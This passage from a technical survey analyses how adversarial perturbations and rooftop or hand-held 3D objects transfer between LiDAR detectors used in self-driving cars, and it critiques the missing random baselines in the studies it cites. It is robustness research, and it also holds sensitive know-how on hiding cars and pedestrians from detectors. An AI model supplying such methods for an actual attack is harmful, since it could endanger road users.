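| 3DSSD | 19.1 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| PointRCNN | 14.4 | 58.3 | 64.9 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 56.1 | 72.9 | 91.2 | 79.0 |
| Average | 47.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.9 |

It is safer to ignore differences of one or two percentage points in this table, because the paper reports some results inconsistently. PV-RCNN's white-box result for moved points is 47.96% in the table but 49.80% elsewhere in the paper, and its result for removed points is 63.21% in one place and 61.35% in another. The paper does not explain either gap.

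### Moved points

On average, a detector keeps 47.1% of its mAP when the attacker uses that detector's gradients, and 72.1% when the attacker uses another detector's. About half of the damage therefore transfers, but the amount depends heavily on which detector's gradients the attacker uses.

Perturbations generated against PointRCNN transfer best, leaving the other seven detectors with 58.3% of their mAP on average. Those generated against 3DSSD are next, at 63.2%. Perturbations generated against Voxel R-CNN, SECOND and Part-A², which are all voxel-based, transfer worst, leaving the other detectors with 81.5% to 83.1%.

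Detectors that are easy to attack directly tend to be good sources of perturbations that transfer. Across the eight detectors, the rank correlation between white-box result and average result as a source is 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders. This makes sense, because a perturbation that barely affects the detector it was made for is unlikely to do much damage to others. PointPillars fits the pattern worst. It has the lowest white-box result but ranks only fourth as a source.

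A real attacker could not try every source on the target and keep the best, because that would require access to the target's outputs. This limit would hardly matter here, since PointRCNN's perturbations did the most damage to six of the other seven detectors. On PointPillars, 3DSSD's perturbations did slightly more (80.48% against 81.29%). An attacker who chose PointRCNN after testing it on a few other detectors would have chosen well for nearly any target in the study.

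Similarity between source and target detectors predicts transfer poorly. PointRCNN and 3DSSD both process points directly, yet PointRCNN's perturbations leave 3DSSD with 55.52% and the voxel-based SECOND with only 49.77%. SECOND, Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² have much in common, but perturbations exchanged among them leave an average of 81.3%. The attack is weak on all three, so it could not transfer well among them even if they shared every weakness, and this result therefore does not show that similarity is irrelevant to transfer in general.

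### Why PointRCNN's perturbations hurt SECOND so much

SECOND keeps 49.77% of its mAP under PointRCNN's perturbation and 70.80% under its own. The same pattern appears throughout the table, which seems odd because the transferred attacks don't use the target's gradients. SECOND, Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² each lose more mAP to perturbations from any of the five detectors outside their group than to their own white-box attack, and less to perturbations from the other detectors in the group.

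Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the white-box attack, which is weaker on voxel-based detectors because points in the same voxel share a gradient. PointRCNN has no voxels, so each point has its own gradient and can move without crossing a voxel boundary. The attack can therefore find displacements that distort the object's shape, and SECOND receives the distorted shape regardless of its own gradients.

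In the earlier example, SECOND's shared gradient moved two points from 11 and 14 cm to 21 and 24 cm, where they again shared a voxel. If PointRCNN's gradients instead move the first point forwards and the second back, the points land at 21 and 4 cm. SECOND's grid then has two occupied voxels, 20 cm apart, instead of one. The same changes across a car door would turn a thin surface into a thick, ragged one.

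This mechanism is plausible, but the study does not count how many voxels each attack fills or empties. Perturbation size may also contribute. Under the same budget, PointRCNN's perturbations changed the cloud slightly more than SECOND's, with an average Chamfer distance of 0.0142 compared with 0.0125. But size cannot explain everything, because PDV's perturbations have the same Chamfer distance as SECOND's and leave the other detectors with 68.2%, compared with 82.3% for SECOND's.

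### PointPillars as source and target

Zhang and colleagues report that PointPillars is vulnerable to moved points. In their table, it also ranks fourth of the eight detectors as a source of perturbations, and its perturbations do more damage to SECOND, Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² than those detectors' own white-box attacks do. This contradicts their claim that perturbations from PointPillars do not significantly affect other detectors.

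The ranking slightly overstates how well perturbations from PointPillars transfer, because every other source is also tested on PointPillars, the hardest target to affect by transfer. On the six targets that PointPillars and PV-RCNN share, PV-RCNN's perturbations are marginally more damaging (68.7% against 69.4%). PointPillars might therefore belong in fifth place, but it would still be well ahead of the three weak voxel-based sources. Cheng and colleagues even report PointPillars as the best source when the attack places objects in the scene instead of moving points.

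The claim is fair only relative to the perturbation's effect on PointPillars itself. The perturbation cuts PointPillars' mAP by 92.7% and the other detectors' mAP by an average of 31.5%.

Of the target detectors in the study, PointPillars shows the largest difference between its own perturbation and those computed on other detectors. It keeps 7.28% of its mAP under its own and between 80.48% and 95.44% under the others. The authors attribute this to its unusual encoding. A perturbation computed on PointPillars can exploit each point's offset from the centre of its pillar, while one computed on another detector does not account for the pillar grid.

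Some of the paper's tests of defences support this explanation. One defence enlarges the attacked clouds by 2.5% before running the detector, then shrinks the predicted boxes to match. Enlargement barely changes the shape of a car, but it moves a point 20 m from the sensor by 50 cm, or about three pillar widths, so the point ends up in a different pillar and at a different position within it.

| Detector under its own attack | No change (%) | Cloud enlarged by 2.5% (%) | Cloud rotated by 22.5° (%) |
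|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 52.13 | 59.52 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 19.38 | 31.56 |
| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 15.86 | 25.44 |

Enlarging the cloud restores nearly half of PointPillars' accuracy but does almost nothing for the two detectors that have no grid. This suggests that much of the original perturbation works only at one alignment with the grid. Enlargement isn't a real defence, though, because PointPillars' accuracy fell back to 7.71% when the attacker computed the perturbation on the enlarged cloud.

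Even after enlargement, PointPillars' own perturbation leaves it with 52.13%, far below the average of 87.9% for perturbations from other detectors. Alignment therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from what PointPillars has learned.

### Removed points

The results for removed points depend more on the source detector than on the target. The average share of mAP that detectors keep ranges from 49.1% when PDV is the source to 69.2% when PointRCNN is, a difference of 20 percentage points, while the target averages differ by less than 10. When the attacker uses PDV's gradients to choose which points to remove, the seven other detectors keep between 43.85% and 53.14% of their mAP. With PointRCNN's gradients, they keep between 64.73% and 74.06%.

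Knowing the target's gradients gives a removal attack no advantage on average. Detectors keep an average of 62.5% of their performance under their own removal attack and 61.3% under another detector's. In 31 of the 56 transfer pairs, the target does worse than under its own attack. PointRCNN is the extreme case, since attacks from all seven other detectors lower its performance more than its own attack does.

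The table fits much better with the explanation that removing points takes away information any detector would need than with the explanation that it triggers an error peculiar to one detector. Lost information should reduce every detector's performance by a similar amount, whereas an attack that relied on a detector's peculiar errors should work best on the detector whose gradients chose the points and vary from one pairing to the next.

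The results of rotating the point cloud support the same conclusion. On average across the eight detectors, a 22.5° rotation raises the mAP ratio from 47.29% to 59.88% under moved points, but only from 62.27% to 63.03% under removed points. Rotation can disrupt a pattern that depends on exact coordinates but cannot restore removed points.

Zhang and colleagues retrained each detector on attacked scans and then attacked it again. For moved points, average mAP under attack rose from 34.5 to 63.3. For removed points, it rose only from 45.0 to 51.2, still more than 20 points below the retrained detectors' mAP on clean scans. This is a third indication that removing points does more than deceive the detectors, because training should otherwise have helped more.

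The figure for moved points probably overstates the recovery. Three of the retrained detectors, SECOND, PDV and Part-A², score higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. PDV, for example, reaches 87.61 mAP under attack and 71.65 without it. An attack computed from the true boxes can leave traces of their locations in the scan, and a network trained on such scans may learn to use these traces.

The effect of the lost information depends on which 2% of the points are removed, and this selection varies greatly with the source detector. Chamfer distance gives some idea of the difference. When an attack only removes points, each surviving point has an exact match in the original cloud, so the measure depends on how far each deleted point lies from its nearest surviving neighbour. It is 0.0074 for points selected using Part-A² and 0.1116, about fifteen times as much, for those selected using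 PointPillars. The PointPillars attack must have deleted more isolated points or cleared whole patches, while the Part-A² attack thinned out dense surfaces.

Yet these two attacks transfer about equally well, leaving the other detectors with 62.9% and 65.0%. The PDV and SECOND attacks have almost the same Chamfer distance (0.0267 and 0.0260), but leave 49.1% and 67.3%. The amount of empty space an attack creates is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. It would be more useful to know how many of the points each attack deleted were on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and how many were on the road and buildings, but the paper does not report this.

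### Added points

Adding points has the weakest effect of the three attacks. Transferred points leave a detector with 87.9% of its mAP on average, or 90.3% if PDV is excluded as a source. PointPillars is a middling source for the other two attacks but the worst source for this one, leaving detectors with 94.4% of their mAP.

The small budget may be part of the reason, since 164 points are far fewer than 2% of a KITTI scan. Adding more points might still be harmful.

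PDV is the exception, as points added with its gradients leave the other detectors with 71.0% on average. Six of the seven lose more to PDV's points than to a white-box attack with their own gradients, and the seventh, 3DSSD, does almost equally badly under both (68.30% and 68.27%). The difference can be large. Voxel R-CNN, for example, keeps 91.45% under the attack with its own gradients and 72.51% under the attack with PDV's.

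Zhang and colleagues suggest that PDV is sensitive to added and removed points because its confidence depends partly on how many points a box contains. That could explain why the attack generated on PDV reduces it to 64.14%, but not why the points from that attack damage seven detectors that lack this feature. PDV is also the least affected target when the added points come from attacks on other detectors, keeping 91.3% on average, which would not be expected if it were sensitive to extra points in general.

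PDV's gradients may be unusually good at locating the places important for every detector, which would better explain the pattern. The removal and addition attacks both start from the points with the largest gradients, and PDV is the best source detector for both.

This would also explain why PointRCNN is the best source for moved points and the worst for removed ones. Moving points depends mainly on the direction of each gradient, while removing them depends on its size. PointRCNN's gradients may give good directions for moving points but a poor ranking of which points to remove. No single source model is therefore best for every attack, and one chosen by testing moved points could be a poor choice for the others.

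### Perturbations from a segmentation network

Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on PointNet++, a point-based network trained here for segmentation rather than detection, and applied them to the eight detectors. They call this a cross-task attack. In a cross-domain attack, they computed perturbations on detectors trained on Waymo and applied them to detectors trained on KITTI. Both attacks moved points within a 10 cm budget. The table gives the mAP ratio for each under PGD, with PointRCNN, the best source among the KITTI detectors, for comparison.

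| Target | PointRCNN as source (%) | Segmentation network as source (%) | Waymo-trained source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 49.77 | 48.09 | 84.03 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 58.47 | 59.95 | 54.62 |
| PDV | 59.69 | 61.72 | 66.34 |
| Part-A² | 52.59 | 47.43 | 64.10 |
| PointPillars | 81.29 | 80.23 | 90.69 |
| PV-RCNN | 50.65 | 43.20 | 78.12 |
| 3DSSD | 55.52 | 62.15 | 37.07 |
| PointRCNN | (white-box) | 56.88 | 40.60 |

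The segmentation network is as good a source as the best detector, PointRCNN. On the seven targets they share, its perturbations leave an average of 57.5%, compared with 58.3% for PointRCNN's. They harm four detectors (SECOND, Voxel R-CNN, Part-A² and PV-RCNN) more than those detectors' own white-box attacks do. An attacker therefore does not need a source network that produces boxes or resembles the target.

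Both sources extract their features with PointNet++, and PointRCNN's first stage labels points as foreground or background, which is a simple form of segmentation. The two columns may match because of this shared design, so the experiment is weaker evidence that any segmentation network would work as a source. A voxel-based segmentation network would be a useful test, because its gradients should have the same problem as SECOND's.

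### Perturbations from detectors trained on Waymo

The paper does not state which Waymo-trained detector supplied the perturbation for each target. It was probably one with the same architecture as the target. The results for the two point-based detectors fit this reading. 3DSSD keeps 37.07% and PointRCNN 40.60%, while no other KITTI-trained detector reduces either below 55%.

If that reading is correct, the test represents an attacker who knows the target's design but must train a copy on different data. For 3DSSD and PointRCNN, such a copy works better for the attack than any other detector trained on KITTI. For PointPillars it is almost useless, since the mAP ratio rises from 7.28% to 90.69%. The perturbation that nearly disables PointPillars would then depend on a particular set of weights or a particular grid, not just on how PointPillars encodes points.

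The voxel-based detectors don't follow a clear pattern. SECOND keeps 84.03%, more than under its own white-box attack, while Voxel R-CNN keeps 54.62%, less than under any perturbation in the KITTI matrix. Part-A² also does worse than under its own attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models may have inherent vulnerabilities that attacks from unrelated data can exploit, but a weak white-box attack is enough to explain why a transferred one is more effective. It doesn't explain why SECOND and Voxel R-CNN, which have similar designs, differ by almost 30 points.

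The average over all eight targets is 64.45%, compared with 47.29% for the white-box attack. The change of dataset, which is the paper's tentative explanation, may not account for all of the difference, because any transfer attack loses some strength when it moves to a new set of weights. Isolating the effect of the dataset would require a second copy of each detector, trained on KITTI from a different random seed.

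### What a random change would have done

None of these transfer tests includes an unoptimised baseline, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The perturbation optimised on PointRCNN leaves SECOND with 49.77% of its mAP. If random movements of the same size left SECOND with 95%, about 45 points of the damage would come from the optimisation. If they left it with 55%, only about 5 points would, and most of the apparent transfer would be the effect of noise.

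The second possibility is plausible. In the segmentation tests by Tao and colleagues, randomly moving points by up to 10 cm along each axis did almost as much damage on street scans as the optimised attacks. Random movement would also produce the scattering that might explain PointRCNN's effect on SECOND.

The closest thing to a baseline in Zhang and colleagues' paper is a "jitter" test, which imitates sensor error and vibration by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm to each coordinate of every point. The average displacement in three dimensions is then about 9.6 cm, close to the 10 cm budget. This matches the budget only roughly, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and about 43% of the points would move more than 10 cm.

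The test was meant to compare ordinary detectors with ones trained on attacked scans. The paper plots the scores on radar charts without printing the values, which prevents a precise comparison with the transfer results. It reports its other simulated faults the same way. One of them, crosstalk between sensors, adds displaced copies of 0.8% of the points and could otherwise have served as a rough baseline for added points.

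The matrix offers some indirect evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Perturbations from Part-A² and PointRCNN had the same budget, but left other detectors with 83.1% and 58.3% respectively. Moving points by up to 10 cm is therefore not enough to cause the larger loss, and the way they move must matter. This comparison can't replace a test with random noise, because the Part-A² attack moves all the points in a voxel together, which may preserve an object's shape better than random movement would.

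An easy matched control would keep the length of every displacement that PGD produced and randomise only the direction. Comparing each transferred perturbation with its randomised version would show how much of the damage depends on the source model's gradients.

One defence tested against the removal attack was to keep a random 95% of the remaining points. This deletes more than twice as many points as the attack did, yet the average mAP ratio hardly changed, from 62.27% to 61.98%. The choice of points evidently matters much more than their number. This is only a partial check, because the random deletion starts from scans that have already lost their most important points. Random deletion from a clean scan might do more harm.

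Random deletion across a whole scan would also be too weak a baseline, because most of the deleted points would come from the road, walls and trees, whereas the attack concentrates on points that affect detection. A stricter baseline would delete random points from the objects themselves. This would separate the benefit of knowing where the objects are from the benefit of knowing which of their points matter for detection.

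*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* compares selecting points by their importance to detection with selecting them at random. The attack divides the region around a car into frustums, wedges one degree wide as seen from the sensor, and moves or removes all the points in selected wedges. It selects the wedges using a map, averaged over many scenes, of the parts of a car that contribute most to detection. On PointPillars, attacking the 30 highest-ranked wedges reduced recall to zero, while random selection needed all 50 wedges in the region.

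The maps also transfer. The next table gives the attack success rate on KITTI when the attacker used 30 wedges. Success rate here means the share of targeted cars that disappeared.

| Source of the map | SECOND as target (%) | PointPillars as target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 88.12 | 97.63 |
| PointPillars | 94.84 | 98.88 |
| Both combined | 95.29 | 99.44 |

PointPillars' map works better on SECOND than SECOND's own map does. Points moved using PointPillars' gradients also hurt SECOND more than SECOND's white-box attack did. In both experiments, PointPillars' gradients were more effective for attacking SECOND than SECOND's own gradients were.

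The choice of location transfers here, rather than exact displacements, and moving the chosen points has about the same effect as removing them. This fits the evidence from the removal matrix that detectors rely on many of the same points. But 30 wedges cover more than half of the region and the cars are only 5 to 8 m from the sensor, so much of each car is affected and almost any reasonable map might score highly. The transfer test has no random baseline of its own, so it is unclear how much of the 94.84% is due to PointPillars' map.

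## Transfer of adversarial objects in datasets, simulation and physical tests

An attacker who adds an object to a scene usually starts with an ordinary shape, such as a sphere, and deforms it. Some researchers have also tested the undeformed shape on several detectors, which helps separate the effect of optimising the shape from the effect of putting any unfamiliar object on a car. The tests of moved points by Zhang and colleagues lack this comparison.

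### From shapes to laser points

The object is a mesh, a closed surface of flat triangles that meet at corners called vertices. A simulator sends out rays in the directions of the sensor's laser beams and works out where each ray first hits the mesh. A ray that starts at the sensor's position *o* and travels in direction *d* hits the triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* if

$$o + s\,d = (1-u-v)\,a + u\,b + v\,c, \qquad s > 0,\quad u, v \ge 0,\quad u+v \le 1.$$

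Here *u* and *v* locate the hit within the triangle, and *s* is the distance from the sensor to the hit. The simulator adds *o* + *s d* to the scan as a new LiDAR point.

The sensor fixes *o* and *d*, so reshaping the mesh can change only *s* or make the ray miss. A point on the mesh can therefore move only along its beam, whereas PGD can move a recorded point in any direction. The points on a mesh also cannot move independently, because moving one vertex tilts every triangle that shares it. Small details often have no effect because they fall between beams, which are 14 cm apart at 20 m for a vertical spacing of 0.4°, as on KITTI's sensor.

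A typical mesh in these studies has 162 vertices, which gives the attacker 486 coordinates to adjust, and a single mesh has to work on thousands of cars. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues adjusted three coordinates for every point they moved and started again with each scan. A mesh is therefore much less able to overfit to one scan, though it can still overfit to one detector.

### The first rooftop objects

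*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) is an early study of meshes optimised to make the detector miss the object itself. Tu and colleagues instead put the object on a car's roof and tried to hide the car.

Tu and colleagues tested four detectors: PointRCNN, PointPillars and two versions of PIXOR, a voxel-based detector that predicts boxes in the bird's-eye view. The original PIXOR marks each voxel as occupied or empty, while the density version records how densely points fill it. They optimised each mesh by querying one source detector, then tested it on the others without further queries, so the results on those detectors measure transfer. The table gives the percentage of cars that the target detector found without the mesh but missed with it.

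| Source | PointPillars as target | PointRCNN as target | PIXOR as target | PIXOR (density) as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 57.5 | 28.4 | 54.9 | 38.4 |
| PointRCNN | 20.5 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| PIXOR | 8.2 | 20.1 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
| PIXOR (density) | 7.7 | 20.0 | 66.4 | 80.9 |

The two PIXOR versions share most of their weaknesses. Transfer between PIXOR and PointPillars is mainly one-way. The mesh made to attack PointPillars hides 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, but the mesh made to attack PIXOR hides only 8.2% from PointPillars. Tu and colleagues suggest that detectors which process individual points before merging them vertically are harder to fool with rooftop objects. They found PIXOR much more robust when they gave it a pillar-based input and left the rest of the network unchanged.

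PointRCNN is hard to attack even with a mesh optimized against it. Tu and colleagues think this is because PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car produces too many candidate boxes to suppress. As this explanation predicts, the attack almost never worked close to the sensor and succeeded more often farther away.

Small differences in the table may mean little. Tu and colleagues tested two copies of PIXOR trained on the same data from different random seeds. A mesh optimized against the first copy hid 53.9% of cars from the second, while a mesh optimized against the second hid 73.5% from the first, a gap of almost 20 percentage points.

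The paper plots the effect of the undeformed sphere only for the density version of PIXOR, where it was small. For the original PIXOR, unmodified models of furniture and sports equipment provide a rough baseline. They hid between 14.1% of cars (a chair) and 26.9% (a canoe). The mesh from PointRCNN hid 33.3%, only slightly more than the canoe, although the canoe is much larger, at 3.5 m long. The mesh from PointPillars hid about twice as many cars as the canoe, which is better evidence of transfer.

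Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs reduced the success of newly optimised meshes from 77.3% to 14.4%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary scans. Much of the original weakness probably arose because the training data lacked examples of roof cargo. Other detectors trained on KITTI would have the same gap whatever their design, and even an unoptimised object could cause them to fail.

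### Five detectors and a plain sphere

Cheng and colleagues used the same set-up with PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. They computed each mesh on KITTI's training scans and tested it on separate scans. Their ASR is the relative fall in precision for cars. The values given here are for full 3D boxes unless stated otherwise.

The caption of their transfer table wrongly has the columns as sources and the rows as targets. The rows are labeled "Source Model", and the table splits those for two-stage detectors by the stage at which the attacker computed the loss, a distinction that makes sense only for a source.

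With the rows as sources, the results for a mesh computed on Voxel R-CNN are as follows.

| Target | Plain sphere: ASR (%) | Mesh from Voxel R-CNN: ASR (%) | Mesh from the target itself: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 24.64 | 44.26 |
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 15.60 | 37.30 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 16.56 | 30.69 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 11.69 | 17.15 |

On average, the sphere lowers precision by 18.2% and the mesh optimised on Voxel R-CNN lowers it by 17.1%. Optimising the sphere therefore gave no overall advantage against the other detectors, and it made the object less effective against PV-RCNN.

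Without the sphere for comparison, 17.1% would look like moderate transfer, because it is about half of the 32% that white-box meshes achieve on these four detectors. In the matrices of Zhang and colleagues, moved points also kept about half of their effect, and some of that remaining effect could likewise come from something other than transfer.

The mesh works on Voxel R-CNN itself, where its ASR is 18.7 points higher than the sphere's, slightly more than the 18.0-point gain from optimisation on PointPillars. Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors that are easier to attack produce meshes that transfer better. But Voxel R-CNN looks harder to attack than PointPillars mainly because the sphere affects it less. The optimisation settings may also affect transfer. The steps for Voxel R-CNN were a hundredth the size of those for PointRCNN, so its mesh may have stayed closer to a sphere.

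### PointRCNN as the source

Meshes from PointRCNN transfer much better. One of them lowers the precision of PointPillars by 57.32%, more than twice the effect of the sphere and more than the 44.26% from the mesh computed on PointPillars. The same mesh lowers the precision of SECOND by 26.66%, compared with 9.62% for the sphere and 17.15% for the mesh computed on SECOND. It lowers the precision of Voxel R-CNN by only 15.97%, less than five points more than the sphere does.

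Perturbations that moved points also transferred best when they were generated on PointRCNN, and they again hurt SECOND more than SECOND's own perturbations did. Two very different attacks gave this result, which suggests that PointRCNN's gradients are unusually useful for attacking other detectors.

PointPillars was the hardest target for transferred movements but lost the most precision to PointRCNN's mesh. This difference may arise because its pillars have no vertical divisions. Points on a rooftop object fall into the same pillars as the car below and change the features that describe the car. In a voxel-based detector, the object mostly occupies separate cells above the roof.

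The 57.32% on PointPillars is the best result from four meshes that Cheng and colleagues computed on PointRCNN with different losses. The other three reached between 42.72% and 49.40%, far above the sphere. On SECOND, the four ranged from 9.68%, no better than the sphere, to 26.66%. The mesh that most affected PointRCNN was the least effective on both SECOND and Voxel R-CNN, so an attacker selecting a mesh by its effect on the source would have chosen badly for those targets.

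### Hidden cars and misplaced boxes

The sphere is much less effective in the bird's-eye-view evaluation, which ignores height. Its ASR falls from 26.29% to 7.09% on PointPillars, from 11.16% to 1.18% on Voxel R-CNN and from 9.62% to 1.31% on SECOND. Most of its effect in 3D must therefore come from errors in the height or vertical position of the box.

Suppose a detector's box matches a 1.5 m tall car exactly, except that its top is 70 cm too high because the box includes part of the adversarial object. The IoU is then 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and the car counts as missed at the usual threshold of 0.7. A self-driving car would still detect the car in front of it. An ASR based on 3D boxes can greatly overstate how often an object hides a car.

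This may also help explain why the two studies' results for PointPillars differ. Tu and colleagues scored detectors only in the bird's-eye view, so their 8.2% for PIXOR's mesh on PointPillars doesn't include purely vertical errors.

PointRCNN's mesh passes this stricter test. In the bird's-eye view, it lowers PointPillars' precision by 24.44%, compared with 7.09% for the sphere. Voxel R-CNN's mesh does no better than the sphere, lowering it by 7.08%. One of PointPillars' meshes also passes, lowering PointRCNN's precision by 21.21%, compared with 10.16% for the sphere and 26.74% for PointRCNN's own mesh.

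Size may account for part of these gains. Cheng and colleagues found that meshes with a larger area seen from above transferred better in the bird's-eye view. A sphere enlarged to match each finished mesh's area would be a fairer baseline than the original sphere, because it would separate the benefit of shape from that of size.

### Adding queries to a transfer attack

In their "black-box" experiments, Cheng and colleagues also let the attacker query the target detector. The attacker computed each step from the source detector's gradient and kept it only if it lowered the target's loss.

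The extra information should help, but the best results with PointRCNN as the source are worse than without queries.

| Target | Plain sphere: ASR (%) | Transfer without queries: ASR (%) | Guided by queries: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 57.32 | 47.41 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16 | 16.44 | 15.58 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 26.66 | 17.90 |

The acceptance rule may be too strict. It tests each step on the current scan, so it can reject a change that would help on most other scans. If it rejects enough steps, the object stays close to a sphere. The results with PV-RCNN as the source fit this explanation, since they are within about a percentage point of the sphere's on every target. On PointPillars, for example, the better of two runs reaches 26.50%, compared with 26.29% for the sphere.

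In these experiments, PointRCNN is a more effective source than PointPillars on all three targets that they share: 24.43% against 22.58% on PV-RCNN, 15.58% against 11.09% on Voxel R-CNN and 17.90% against 15.27% on SECOND. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless name PointPillars as the most effective source. This table's caption also swaps sources and targets. The highest numbers are in the PointPillars column, where PointPillars is the target, so anyone who followed the caption would mistake the most vulnerable detector for the best source.

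### From KITTI to a simulator

To test transfer between datasets, Cheng and colleagues placed meshes computed on KITTI in KITTI-CARLA, a set of scans that the CARLA simulator generates in KITTI's format. They tested each mesh on the same detector as before, with the same weights, so only the scenes were new.

| Detector | Sphere in CARLA: ASR (%) | Optimised mesh in CARLA: ASR (%) | Gain over sphere in CARLA (points) | Gain over sphere on KITTI (points) |
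|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 48.28 | 61.90 | 13.6 | 22.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 41.21 | 40.54 | −0.7 | 9.2 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 32.01 | 31.86 | −0.2 | 18.7 |
| SECOND | 46.98 | 45.97 | −1.0 | 7.5 |

The ASRs are higher than on KITTI, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that their meshes transfer well across datasets. But for three of the four detectors, the plain sphere does at least as well as the optimised mesh, so optimising on KITTI's scans did not help in the simulator, even against the detector used to optimise the mesh. Only PointRCNN's mesh kept much of its advantage over the sphere.

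The ASRs are probably higher because the detectors are weaker on simulated scans. All of them were trained on real scans, so a simulated street is unfamiliar and an added object can do more harm. The scoring also differs, because KITTI-CARLA has no labelled boxes. Cheng and colleagues instead used the boxes that each detector produced on the clean scans, keeping only those that matched points on cars. Each detector is therefore scored on its own set of cars, which excludes any that it missed in the clean scans. This allows a fair comparison between a sphere and a mesh on one detector, but not between detectors.

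A further test placed the objects in moving traffic and used only the PointPillars detector. The four scenarios involved a car cutting in, a car to follow, a car to follow past an obstacle and a car to overtake. Averaged over the four, precision was 0.59 with no object, 0.51 with the sphere, 0.48 with a mesh made by the method of Tu and colleagues, and 0.34 with a mesh made by Cheng and colleagues' default method. The sphere therefore lowered precision by about a third as much as the strongest mesh did.

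When Cheng and colleagues added noise to the scans, the corresponding averages were 0.66, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.21, and the sphere's share rose to about two thirds. Oddly, noise also improved precision when there was no object, from 0.59 to 0.66, and the paper does not explain why. These tests show that the object's effect persists across a range of positions and distances. They don't measure whether the simulated car braked too late or collided, and they used only one detector, so they can't show whether the effect transfers between models.

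### Pedestrians carrying objects

In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to hide pedestrians instead of cars. Their method adjusts a text prompt, such as a description of a person holding an umbrella, and a generator turns the prompt into a 3D model. They optimised the prompts on PointRCNN and averaged the results over six detectors: PointRCNN, IA-SSD, SAFDNet, VoxelNeXt, HEDNet and PDV. An attack succeeds if no detected box overlaps the pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.1. This is much stricter than the 0.7 threshold for cars, under which a slightly misplaced box counts as a success.

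In a separate test, Li and colleagues covered parts of the pedestrian with plain cubes. Both tests used CARLA, and the results of both are averages over the same six detectors.

| Change to the pedestrian | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Objects from optimised prompts | 87.7 |
| Plain cube over the torso | 80.4 |
| Plain cube over the feet | 78.1 |
| Objects from random prompts | 71.0 |
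| Plain cube over the head | 52.3 |

Random prompts hide the pedestrian 71.0% of the time, and optimisation raises this by 16.7 points. A cube over the torso comes within about seven points of the optimised objects without using any gradients. Which part of the body is covered seems to matter more than the exact shape of the object.

The average of 87.7% appears to include PointRCNN, which is the source detector, not a transfer target. In another test, the method achieved 94.6% on PointRCNN alone. If that figure applies here, the other five detectors average 86.3%, so removing the source makes little difference. A partial version of the method, which optimised only the verb in the prompt, reached 62.8%, less than random prompts did. This suggests that results could plausibly vary by several points between runs by chance, which makes the 16.7-point gain less certain.

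Some successes may also involve pedestrians the detectors would have missed without the attack. In the three simulated scenes, detectors found 76.4% to 96.3% of the unmodified pedestrians, and the definition of success does not exclude those they missed.

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues claim that their attack, which uses road posters to make detectors report cars that are not there, generalises to many detectors. They report results for six detectors but do not test one detector's poster on another, so the claim may mean only that the method works when the attacker repeats it on each detector. All six use cameras, and the study used LiDAR only to label scenes for the physical experiment, so it is not evidence about transfer between LiDAR detectors. It does provide another example of a strong unoptimised baseline. On one detector, a poster with an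 ordinary photograph of a vehicle succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the optimised poster.

### Printed objects and real sensors

Simulations leave out several things that could change an object's effect. Tu and colleagues add the mesh's points to the recorded scan without removing any, although a real object would hide whatever was behind it. Cheng and colleagues set the reflectivity of every point to zero to isolate the effect of shape, but a real object returns some measurable intensity, which many detectors use.

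A real sensor may also miss the details that optimisation produces. In *AE-Morpher* (2024), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues compared the points an attacker intends a sensor to record from an irregular object with those it does record, and often found large differences. With beams 0.2° apart, neighbouring points are 17.5 cm apart at 50 m, so a slight movement of the car can change which bumps the beams hit. When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt such objects with larger, flatter surfaces, the average success rate in simulation rose by 38.64%. On real sensors, the rebuilt objects hid a car 71.4% of the time on average as the distance varied over a 12 m range.

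This affects transfer because, if a sensor records an object's overall bulk but misses its finer details, the object will behave more like its unoptimised starting shape. A physical test then needs a plain object for comparison even more than a simulation does.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* reports a physical test in which a vehicle with a LiDAR sensor drove past a printed, optimised object. The detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, missed the object in all 36 frames, and missed a plain box in 6 of 18. The optimised object clearly evaded detection more often, but consecutive frames from one drive are not independent trials, and the test used only one detector.

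Cheng and colleagues printed one of their objects and put it on a small car in front of a vehicle with a LiDAR sensor. They report that the attack worked, but they don't give a success rate, the number of trials, or a result for a printed sphere. They left physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of standard procedures.

Li and colleagues have the most extensive physical results. Volunteers walked towards a parked car with a 128-beam sensor, and one of them carried the chosen objects in ten poses. Success rates ranged from 81.6% for PDV to 90.6% for VoxelNeXt. PointRCNN, at 84.6%, was the fifth most affected of the six detectors. The paper does not state whether the objects in this test came from prompts optimised on PointRCNN. If they did, the attack succeeded more often on four of the other five detectors than on the source. That would be unusually strong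 transfer, or it could mean that carrying a large object in front of the body hides a person from any detector. No volunteers carried randomly chosen objects for comparison, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

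## Perturbations trained to work across scenes and detectors

Like a rooftop mesh, a perturbation of a whole scan can overfit to the scenes or to the detector used to compute it. Several attacks are designed to avoid one or both kinds of overfitting.

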